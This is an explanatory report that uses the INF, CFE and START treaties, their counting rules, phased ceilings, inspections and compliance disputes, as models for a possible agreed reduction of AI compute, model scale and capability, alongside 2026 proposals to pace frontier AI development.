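# Phased arms reduction treaties as models for reducing AI: INF, CFE, START and New START

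## How a reduction treaty works, and what reducing AI could mean

An arms reduction treaty commits states to get rid of weapons they already own, down to stated numbers by stated dates. This is more demanding than a freeze, which lets states keep what they have. Washington and Moscow concluded several such treaties between 1987 and 2010, and four that took effect offer detailed models of how to count weapons and get rid of them. The INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty of 1987 covered medium-range missiles. The CFE (Conventional Armed Forces in Europe) Treaty of 1990, concluded with twenty other states, covered tanks, artillery and aircraft. START I (1991) and New START (2010) covered long-range nuclear weapons. None of the four operates today. START I expired in 2009, the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and in 2023 Russia left the CFE Treaty and the NATO members suspended it. New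 START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

There is no reduction treaty for artificial intelligence. An *AI drawdown* would be an agreed, scheduled reduction in a country's computing power for AI, the scale of its models, or the AI capability it has in use.

### Five working parts

Reduction treaties have five parts: a baseline declaration, a counting rule, ceilings with dates, an elimination procedure and inspection. In an invented example, two rivals, Arden and Belmar, agree that each will end with at most 500 warheads. Arden owns 800 missiles, of which 500 are small ones with one warhead each and 300 are large ones that hold up to three. Belmar owns 350 small missiles and 150 large ones.

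Each state first hands over a *baseline declaration*, a list of all its missiles with their types and locations. The list covers deployed missiles, which are ready for use, and non-deployed ones, which are in depots, repair shops or railway wagons. Every later figure is calculated by subtracting from this list, so a false declaration makes those figures wrong too. If Arden leaves 100 large missiles off, it can make every promised cut in front of inspectors and still keep 100 uncounted missiles.

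Large missiles carry one, two or three warheads under a closed nose cone, so neither side can easily see how many the other has, and neither military wants foreigners opening all of its missiles. The two states therefore agree on a *counting rule* that treats every large missile as carrying two warheads, whatever it holds. Warheads counted this way are called *attributed warheads*. Arden has 500 + (300 × 2) = 1,100 of them and Belmar has 350 + (150 × 2) = 650. The true totals may be higher or lower, but anyone who can count missiles can check the attributed totals. The rule also gives Arden a reason to scrap large missiles loaded with a single warhead first, because it gives up one warhead and gets credit for two.

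Next, the states set the ceilings and dates, which make up the *reduction schedule*. Arden has to remove 600 attributed warheads and Belmar 150. In the CFE Treaty, this amount is called a *reduction liability*. The states allow six years for the reductions and set *interim ceilings* at years two and four. They could apply the same interim ceilings to both states, or they could have each state remove a third of its own liability by year two and another third by year four.

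| | Arden, either method | Belmar, same ceiling for both | Belmar, a third of its liability each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,100 | 650 | 650 |
| After two years | 900 | 650 | 600 |
| After four years | 700 | 650 | 550 |
| After six years | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Arden's path is the same either way, but Belmar's differs because it is already below ceilings of 900 and 700. Under the common ceiling, Belmar scraps nothing for four years while Arden destroys 200 large missiles.

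An *elimination procedure* defines what counts as scrapping a weapon. Arden and Belmar might agree that a missile stops counting once its owner has cut its body in two at a declared site and left the halves in the open for thirty days, where satellites can photograph them. Without such a rule, a state could move missiles into a warehouse and report them scrapped.

Inspectors check the baseline, watch the eliminations, and then make short-notice visits for as long as the treaty lasts. Inspections are the part of a treaty that states dislike most. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that the other side could use in a war. This problem blocked talks altogether in the early Cold War. *Arms Inspection*, a study of that deadlock, gives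 the rival slogans as "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no more disarmament than there is control". Phased cuts offer both camps a compromise, since each round of cuts can come with its own round of access.

### Why rivals cut in steps

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to lower the cost of preparing for it. A smaller arsenal is only a means to those aims, and a reduction that leaves one side vulnerable halfway through could undermine them. Schuster, who worked on arms control studies at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the 1960s, said that a violation should at worst start an arms race, not a war.

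Reducing in stages helps to meet that standard because it limits what a party loses if the other cheats. Suppose Arden went straight to 500 warheads while Belmar secretly kept all 650 of its own. Arden would then have fewer warheads than Belmar, though it was much the stronger side when it signed. With stages, Arden would learn of the cheating around the two-year mark, when it still had 900.

Schelling had made the general point a year earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two parties who each promise a large gift to charity if the other gives too will both be tempted to let the other pay first. If they split the gifts into small instalments, neither risks more than one at a time. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) say Schelling was perhaps the first to state this idea, and they turn it into a theorem.

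In their model, two players choose a level of cooperation in every period, which for disarmament is how far a state has disarmed. Each player gains from the other's cuts and loses by its own, so each would like the other to cut while it makes no further cuts itself. The players can never go back to a lower level. This protects the cuts already made, but it also takes away the usual punishment for cheating, which is to rearm. A wronged player can only withhold cuts it has not yet made, so there must always be some left to withhold, and no equilibrium allows full disarmament in one move.

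One of their examples gives a feel for the path. A player's payoff in each period is the other's level minus half the square of its own, and the best joint outcome is a level of 1 for both. The players discount the future by a factor δ, which is close to 1 if they are patient. On the fastest path that holds together, standing still and carrying on are worth exactly the same to a player at every date, which gives

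cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + (cₜ² − cₜ₋₁²) / 2δ

where cₜ is the level in period t. With δ = 0.8 the highest opening level that works is 0.4. After that come 0.5, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, in ever smaller steps towards 0.8. The path never reaches 1, because near full disarmament one more joint cut adds almost nothing, while skipping one's own share still saves a real cost. More patient players get closer. So do players who move more often, since less discounting falls between one step and the next, and that is an argument for frequent small cuts over rare large ones.

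Real treaties differ from the model in two ways. In the model, both players see every move immediately, so they don't need inspectors. The model also has no final date. If the players know which cut is last, neither can enforce it by threatening to withhold later cuts, and Lockwood and Thomas point out that in one version of the game cooperation then unravels from the end backwards. The INF Treaty had a final date, but its parties still reached zero. Something outside the model must have kept them complying, perhaps the prospect of further treaties or the option of building new missiles.

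The model applies most directly to AI on the question of reversibility. If players can reverse their cooperation, the threat of doing so is enough to keep patient players cooperating fully from the first day. Missiles sawn in half are slow to replace, and shredded chips would be too, but a switched-off data centre might be running again within days. So it seems a shutdown could proceed faster than a programme of destruction, though a state that cheated could also restart quickly.

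Phased steps also give each party evidence of whether its rival will comply. If the rival has met two deadlines, that record is a better guide to the third than any declaration. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control builds on earlier successes, and that US-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons fostered more of them. This history is only suggestive, because the same improvement in relations could explain both the early agreements and the later ones. Chisik (1998), writing about trade, argues that cooperation starts slowly and then deepens because partners who cut tariffs reorganise their industries around each other, which makes a later break more expensive. Closing a weapons production line might similarly make it more expensive to abandon an arms treaty.

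One objection to reducing in steps is that it gives opponents time to stop the process. Governments change, and each stage gives them another chance to refuse. The US and Russian presidents signed START II in January 1993 to cut further than START I. The US Senate took three years to approve it and the Russian parliament took seven, and it never took effect. The objection is stronger for AI than it was for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may move on while diplomats are still negotiating. Arden and Belmar gave themselves six years, and ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026.

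### What there is to reduce

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Training* produces a model by processing a huge amount of data and adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, until its outputs improve. *Inference* is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it can copy it.

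A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, would finish the training in about 17 days. A thousand would need nearly six months, so removing nine chips in ten would delay this model but not prevent it.

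That arithmetic is one reason to keep apart the three things that an AI drawdown could reduce.

*Installed compute* means the chips a country has. Chips are physical objects, so a state can list, ship or destroy them, and inspectors can count them.

*The scale of models and training runs* means how many FLOP a developer may put into one model. The parties would lower that limit over time and could do so without removing any chips. *Algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods and data, would weaken the limit because it lets developers build a more capable model with the same FLOP. Some existing models would also be above the new limit, and a state that deletes a model's files has no obvious way to prove that it kept no copy.

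*Capability in use* means what the AI systems in use in a country can do, and how much of it they actually do. It comes closest to what people worry about, and it is the hardest to count. Fujimoto and Benz contrast it with missile inspection under the INF Treaty, where inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They find no comparable measurement for AI. Attempts to read a model's workings from its weights have not produced evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

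A country can reduce one of the three without reducing the others. It might halve its chips and keep running its best model for fewer users. Or it might stop all large training runs and use the idle chips for inference, which would increase its capability in use.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Writing about AI governance often compares AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison in four areas: the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy say that AI is software, that private companies lead it, that it changes fast, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz's main finding is that most uses of the analogy survive these objections because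 they do not need the two technologies to be alike. Authors borrow a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, collect failures to avoid, and cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously discussed radical measures before.

The sample favours that conclusion, because Hatz kept only works that discuss a nuclear case and then recommend something for AI. Writers who think the comparison useless were therefore unlikely to be included. Many authors in the sample focus on hardware because software is difficult to inspect. Some argue that checking chips could be about as manageable as checking missiles was. Others warn that chips give off no radiation to detect, and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel. The INF Treaty and START appear in the review mainly as precedents for limits on military AI and for verification, with no discussion of timetables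 or counting rules.

The Baruch Plan, one of the failures in the survey, is relevant to any pair of unequal rivals. In 1946 the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. According to one interpretation Hatz reports, Moscow saw the plan as a scheme to make the American lead permanent.

### Pacing, not cutting

The leading public proposals of 2026 would slow AI down without reducing it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want the option prepared and are not asking for a slowdown now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines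 pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level gets developed, which means that capability still rises.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in September and published a legislative outline on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but none of the proposed or adopted measures takes any chips out of service.

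Governments have asked for less than reductions. Six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The suspicion that sank the Baruch Plan has already surfaced over AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and Chinese negotiators could easily see that combination the way Moscow saw the American offer in 1946. Two published drafts go beyond pacing to cover hardware. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit training runs and clusters of chips, and the AI Futures Project's Plan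 A is a proposed US-China deal on declared computing power.

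## The INF Treaty: two unequal missile forces reduced to zero in three years

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It could hit most of Western Europe but not the mainland United States. In 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries, while also offering talks. Several later proposals would have let each side keep some missiles. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Washington proposed in 1985 to limit each side to 140 launchers in Europe, and at the Reykjavik summit a year later the two sides agreed on a limit of 100 warheads each worldwide. In July 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted a limit of zero. He and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty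 that December, and it took effect on 1 June 1988.

The treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. It classed those with ranges above 1,000 kilometres as "intermediate-range" and the rest as "shorter-range", and set a separate reduction schedule for each group.

Before signing, the parties exchanged a baseline declaration of every missile, launcher and base as of 1 November 1987. They updated it when the treaty took effect, and inspectors spent July and August 1988 checking it at about 160 sites. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the updated figures. The Soviet Union had 889 intermediate-range missiles: 654 SS-20s, 155 older SS-4s and SS-5s, and 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, which it had tested but never deployed. The United States had 677: 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles. Excluding the SSC-X-4s,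 which had a separate six-month deadline, the Soviet Union had 809 missiles to the United States' 677. The gap was much wider in warheads, because each SS-20 carried three and every other remaining missile carried one. The Soviet Union had (654 × 3) + 155 = 2,117 warheads, and the United States had 677.

### Ceilings counted in warheads

Article IV, as printed in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), set interim ceilings to be met by month 29 and required zero by month 36. It stated the interim ceilings in warheads, although the parties were destroying missiles and launchers and nobody counted the actual warheads. Each missile counted as carrying the maximum number of warheads listed for its type, and each launcher as holding the listed number of missiles. In an analysis that Reagan sent to the Senate with the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the State Department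 explained that these rules were meant to make verification easier. START I later assigned warhead numbers by type as well.

An SS-20 launcher counted as three warheads because it held one missile with three warheads, while an American cruise missile launcher counted as four because it held four missiles with one warhead each. The baseline declaration, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, lists 96 cruise missiles for 24 launchers at one base, not counting spares.

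| Interim ceiling at month 29 | Warheads | If the Soviet force were all SS-20s | If the US force were all cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed launchers | 171 | 57 | 42 |
| Deployed missiles | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| All launchers | 200 | 66 | 50 |
| All missiles | 200 | 66 | 200 |

Each of the four ceilings blocked a way to evade the treaty. If the treaty had limited only deployed missiles, a party could have moved the excess into a depot. It could also have kept hundreds of spare launchers ready for hidden missiles if the treaty had limited missiles but not launchers.

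Both sides had the same ceilings but needed different cuts to reach them. By month 29, Moscow had to remove at least 1,917 attributed warheads and Washington 477. Richter calls this reciprocity of results, as opposed to reciprocity of each step. The treaty avoided anything like Belmar's four idle years because even the weaker side, the United States, started at more than three times the ceiling and had to make cuts.

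Richter also writes that the method kept the military balance at every stage, which is too generous. Applying the attributed numbers to Richter's own yearly elimination figures gives this path for intermediate-range missiles, again without the SSC-X-4s:

| | Soviet warheads | US warheads |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | 2,117 | 677 |
| After one year | about 1,390 | 513 |
| After two years | about 600 | 351 |
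| Ceiling at month 29 | 200 | 200 |
| Ceiling at month 36 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet lead shrank steadily, but the treaty set no ceiling for the first 29 months of the three-year reduction period. During that time, Article IV only required both parties to begin reducing at once and to continue throughout each phase. After two years the Soviet Union still had 200 SS-20s and had to get down to 66 within five months. The treaty guaranteed parity only for the last seven months, when the forces were small and holding back a few dozen missiles would have mattered most.

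### The ratio rule

A ceiling set in a common unit, such as warheads, lets each party choose which weapons to keep, and a sensible party gives up its best weapons last. For the United States, those were its Pershing II missiles. A Pershing II and a cruise missile each counted as one warhead, but the ballistic Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in minutes, while a cruise missile flies like a small aircraft and takes hours.

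Article IV(2)(a)(v) required that, by month 29, the share of ballistic missiles in a party's intermediate-range force be no higher than it had been on 1 November 1987. On that date the United States had 247 Pershing IIs among 689 missiles, or 36 percent. If it kept the full 200 missiles at month 29, no more than 71 could be Pershing IIs. Without the rule, it could have kept all 120 of its deployed Pershing IIs and still met the other ceilings. Richter overlooks the rule in saying that the United States was free to keep all 120. Richter puts the number actually left in West Germany at 66.

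The rule never constrained the Soviet Union. It excluded the SSC-X-4, which had never been deployed, and the other three Soviet types were all ballistic, so the ballistic share of Soviet missiles was already 100 percent and could not rise. Although the clause was worded identically for both parties, in practice it only protected the Soviet Union against one American missile.

### Shorter-range missiles: disable first, destroy later

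The imbalance was greater for shorter-range missiles. By the updated count, the Soviet Union had 957, hundreds of them deployed, while the United States had 169 old Pershing IAs in storage. An equal interim ceiling would have meant little because the United States had none deployed.

Article V therefore had no interim ceiling. Within 90 days each party had to move its deployed missiles and all its launchers to elimination sites and leave them there. Stored missiles had to follow within 12 months, and each party had to destroy everything within 18. The missile and launcher sites had to be at least 1,000 kilometres apart. Soviet missiles went to Saryozek in Kazakhstan, and the launchers went to Stan'kovo in the western Soviet Union.

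Negotiators called this separation of missiles from their launchers the "corral". Destroying almost a thousand missiles safely takes a long time, but a missile more than 1,000 kilometres from its launcher is not much of a threat before it is destroyed. NATO therefore got most of the security benefit after three months. A party could have put the missiles back on trains, but not quickly and not without satellites detecting it.

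### Production and tests stop on the first day

Reductions took three years, but Article VI banned production and flight tests from the day the treaty took effect. If production had continued, new missiles could have replaced the ones destroyed under inspection. Under the ban, each declared total could only fall, and any new missile was a violation whatever the current ceiling. The White House message defines production as any industrial activity involving the construction of even one missile, stage or launcher, including for a third country.

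The test ban reinforced this, because a missile flying 2,000 kilometres would probably be noticed even though a hidden factory might not be. The State Department argued in its analysis that a party that built missiles secretly could not test them properly without likely detection, and so could not be confident that they worked.

As an exception, each party could destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them during the first six months. The drafters kept this period short so that neither party could use the launches as a disguised test programme.

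Location rules made violations easier to spot during the three years when both sides still legally owned missiles. Every missile had to be in a declared area, at a declared facility or in transit between them, and no transit could last more than 25 days. A photograph of one SS-20 anywhere else would have shown a violation, even if the total number of missiles was unknown.

### One missile brings in its whole type

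Article VII contains the counting rules and what the State Department calls *type rules*. Under a type rule, if one object counts in a certain way, so does every object of its type. If a party had tested or deployed one missile to deliver weapons, all missiles of that type counted as weapon carriers. If one missile had intermediate range, all missiles of its type counted as intermediate-range. If one launcher had held or fired a banned missile, every launcher of its type counted as a launcher for that missile.

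Under the type rules, evidence about one missile was enough to show that the treaty covered every missile of its type. Without these rules, an accuser might have had to show that each of several hundred missiles could carry a warhead 1,000 kilometres, and the owner could have said that a particular batch was for research. A similar rule might suit AI chips, which makers also produce in standard models.

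The parties based other counting rules on features that satellites could see. The Soviet Union kept SS-20s in sealed launch canisters, so each canister counted as a missile unless its owner could convince the other side that it was empty. For missiles stored in pieces, the longest stage counted as a complete missile.

Range was harder to establish. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test, but a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which had to be calculated. Article VII also let the parties test ship- and air-launched cruise missiles from the ground if they used a fixed launcher reserved for tests. Both provisions became important thirty years later.

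### 2,692 missiles destroyed

By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. They burned, exploded, crushed or cut up the missiles following an agreed procedure. Neither side could destroy anything until the other's inspectors had arrived to watch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*. Missiles could also be eliminated by launching them. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk, in the east of the country, while American inspectors watched, but the United States launched none.

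The Soviet Union went faster at first because it had to meet the 18-month deadline. It destroyed 1,022 missiles in the first year, while the United States destroyed 333. Richter counts more than 630 inspections over the three years. Even a reduction to zero was expensive to verify, and the US inspection agency alone had a budget of $120 million a year.

The parties destroyed missiles, launchers and bases, but not the warheads or guidance systems, which they could reuse in other weapons. Other missiles could also still reach the same targets. The Congressional Research Service report *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told senators in 1988 that Moscow could aim its long-range missiles at Europe instead. Henry Kissinger made the same point. The treaty removed a class of weapon and the particular danger of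 mobile missiles close to the front, but most of the destructive capability survived in other forms.

### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

The Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, a single-warhead mobile intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. Its first stage looked like the SS-20's, it travelled in a similar canister, and the same factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled both. Moscow also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister could hide an SS-20.

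The parties addressed the problem in three places. At the factory, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates and watched around the clock for anything large enough to be an SS-20. They could not go in, but they could X-ray rail cars coming out. They could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the length of its second stage, which the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened to look inside.

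In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray three rail cars because the two sides had not yet agreed that the machine was ready for use. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries flew to Votkinsk and settled the matter after five days of meetings.

Inspectors at the bases used neutron detectors to distinguish SS-20s, which carried three warheads, from SS-25s, which carried one. Three warheads give off a different pattern of fast neutrons from one, and the difference was detectable from outside the canister. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured known SS-20s and SS-25s to establish benchmarks, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure that followed. A missile passed if its reading was within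 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings, partly because an SS-20 with a single warhead might have passed the neutron test.

As a third check, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base within six hours and display the missiles to satellites.

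A limit of zero is the easiest to check if inspectors can recognise a banned item, because finding even one proves a violation. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside, so checking the ban required a resident inspection team, an X-ray machine and a set of neutron benchmarks. It also helped that the two missiles differed physically in ways that neither side could easily change or dispute.

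### The SS-23s nobody declared

Moscow declared 239 shorter-range SS-23 missiles and had destroyed them all under inspection by the end of 1989. Early in 1990, an East German news report revealed more of them in East Germany. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials said they had sent SS-23s to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported. Each country had 24, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), so the declaration had left out 72 missiles, nearly a quarter of all known SS-23s.

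The Soviet Union argued that it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, and that the three countries were not parties to it. Washington answered that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. The Soviet legal argument was awkward for the Americans because they had insisted on leaving allies' missiles out of the treaty. Unlike the missiles the Soviets had handed over, West Germany's 72 Pershing IAs were public knowledge, and Moscow had wanted the treaty to cover them. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled that problem by publicly promising to scrap them once the superpowers had eliminated theirs.

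A limit of zero does not make hidden missiles easier to find. Inspectors did not find the SS-23s, and had little chance to, because they could visit only declared sites and the missiles belonged to countries that had declared nothing.

A total ban makes it easier to judge whether a missile breaks the treaty once somebody finds it. Had the treaty allowed each side 300 shorter-range missiles, the ones in East Germany might have been part of the quota, and the United States would have needed a full count to show otherwise. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1990) used the episode to attack the coming START treaty, arguing that if mobile missiles are hard to track under a total ban, it would be impossible to keep track of a permitted number. "Impossible" is too strong, but a limit is harder to verify than a ban.

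Eliminating the missiles the treaty had left out took much longer than carrying out the treaty itself. Bulgaria and Slovakia kept their last few for years, citing cost, the environment and national security, even though the United States offered to help destroy them. Slovakia gave up its last missiles in 2000 and Bulgaria in 2002, eleven years after the superpowers had reached zero.

### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

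The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, ten years after the last eliminations. The ban had no end date, so after that each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to monitor compliance.

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, he said, which was also legal for a short-range weapon. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of intermediate range. If Coats was right, every 9M729 was illegal under the treaty's type rules.

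Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged it but said that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the canister to foreign military attachés, but the United States and its NATO allies stayed away. As American officials pointed out, looking at a canister does not reveal how far a missile can fly, so no inspection of the parked missile could have cleared Russia either. The United States never published its full evidence, though NATO's foreign ministers endorsed its finding in December 2018. Richter notes that by this time the two sides had no shared data to settle the question.

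The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) lists Russia's own accusations. Russia charged that American missile defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles, that target missiles in American defence tests resembled banned ones, and that armed drones were equivalent to ground-launched cruise missiles. China also contributed to the treaty's collapse, although it was never a party. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty barred it from building missiles that its neighbours could build. When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited Chinese missiles as well as Russian cheating. A ban that binds only two countries becomes harder to defend as others acquire the banned weapons. The United States formally withdrew on 2 August 2019.

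Unlike the SS-23 dispute, which was about who owned missiles that everyone agreed were SS-23s, the 9M729 dispute was about whether the missile's range brought it under the treaty. A limit of zero left the parties very little room to compromise. Under a ceiling of a few hundred missiles, they might have counted the 9M729s towards the Russian total and kept arguing about the range. But the United States would accept only the destruction of every 9M729 and its launchers. Russia, which by the American account had already deployed several battalions of them, would not admit that any had to be destroyed.

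## The CFE Treaty: percentage cuts in tanks, artillery and aircraft across 22 states

The INF Treaty required two states to eliminate all the missiles it covered, but the CFE Treaty, which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, let them keep most of their weapons. The negotiators therefore had to agree how many each state could have. Their main aim was to rule out a surprise attack in Europe. The sixteen NATO members formed one group, and the Soviet Union and its five remaining Warsaw Pact allies formed the other.

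The treaty limited five kinds of equipment: tanks, armoured combat vehicles (mostly troop carriers), artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The definitions rely on features an inspector can measure. The text NTI publishes defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle. The limits applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

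### Equal ceilings, unequal cuts

The states exchanged baseline declarations the day before they signed. In the figures that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists, the Soviet Union had 20,694 tanks in the treaty's area, Hungary had 1,345 and Canada had 77. The negotiators gave the two groups equal ceilings, so the group with more weapons had to remove more. FAS's *Reduction Years*, a chapter of the official American history, Harahan and Kuhn's *On-site inspections under the CFE treaty* (1996), gives the holdings and reduction liabilities at signature:

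| | Ceiling for each group | NATO holdings | NATO liability | Eastern holdings | Eastern liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
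| Total | 78,800 | 87,839 | 12,914 | 113,166 | 34,665 |

NATO had to cut more than the difference between its holdings and the treaty limits because its members chose lower limits for themselves, such as a combined 19,142 tanks. Even so, NATO had to remove only 15 percent of its equipment, compared with 31 percent for the Eastern group. Most of NATO's excess was East German equipment that Germany inherited at unification, six weeks before the treaty was signed.

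No state could have more than about a third of the total allowed for both groups combined, which for tanks meant 13,300 out of 40,000. Only the Soviet Union was above any of these limits. Without them, the Soviet Union could have met the group ceilings by making its allies disarm while it kept most of its own forces.

Group ceilings also made it hard to tell which member had broken the treaty if a group went over 20,000 tanks. To fix this, according to the US government's analysis of the articles, which FAS reproduces, each group divided its ceilings into national maximum levels, and each state was responsible only for its own. The Eastern group allotted the Soviet Union 13,150 tanks and split the other 6,850 among five countries. Once a group had allocated its whole ceiling, it could raise one member's level only by lowering another's.

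### A quarter, then 60 percent, then all of it

A state's reduction liability was the difference between its holdings and its national maximum. The treaty used its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater. Each state had to remove at least 25 percent of its liability by month 16, 60 percent by month 28 and all of it by month 40, separately for each category of equipment. The treaty took effect provisionally on 17 July 1992, so the last deadline fell in November 1995. For tanks, the schedule required this of three very different states:

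| Tanks | Soviet Union | United States | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final national maximum | 13,150 | 4,006 | 835 |
| Removed by month 16 | 1,894 | 475 | 128 |
| Removed by month 28 | 4,545 | 1,139 | 306 |
| Removed by month 40 | 7,575 | 1,898 | 510 |

A common interim ceiling, which the INF Treaty had and START I would also have, could not have worked for the CFE Treaty. A ceiling of 15,000 tanks per state would have required the Soviet Union to cut thousands and no other state to cut any. A ceiling low enough to affect Hungary would have required the Soviet Union to give up almost all of its tanks. Percentage cuts required every state with an excess to start reducing in the first phase, so no state could complain that it was disarming while its neighbours waited.

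The percentages were also fairly easy to check, because inspectors could count wrecks at declared sites instead of everything an army still owned. No state could use more than 20 of these sites at once, so that inspectors from the other group could cover them all.

The weakness of this method is that the interim targets measured how much a state had destroyed, not how much it still had. According to the US analysis, a state did not need to have fewer weapons during the 40 months than before. Unlike the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty did not ban production, so a state could scrap 1,000 old tanks, build 1,000 new ones and still be on schedule, as long as it was under its maximum on the last day. The phases therefore did not guarantee any particular military balance at month 16 or month 28. According to the US analysis, their purpose was only to stop states from leaving all the work to the end.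 The drafters did prevent states from bringing in wrecks from elsewhere to destroy, by giving credit only for equipment a state had declared in the area at signature.

Percentage cuts also depend more than fixed ceilings on the baseline declaration. The INF ceiling of 200 warheads at month 29 was the same whatever Moscow declared, but under the CFE Treaty, each tank missing from a state's declaration lowered all three of its reduction targets. A state could legally get the same result by moving weapons out of the treaty area before declaring its holdings.

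### More than 57,000 items go beyond the Urals

In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 141,780 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces west of the Urals. In November 1990 it declared 63,870. It had scrapped, exported or converted some of the missing items, but had moved most of them east. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces moved east, 57,300 in all. Army units in the eastern Soviet Union received about 20,800 of these, and the others went into storage or served as replacements.

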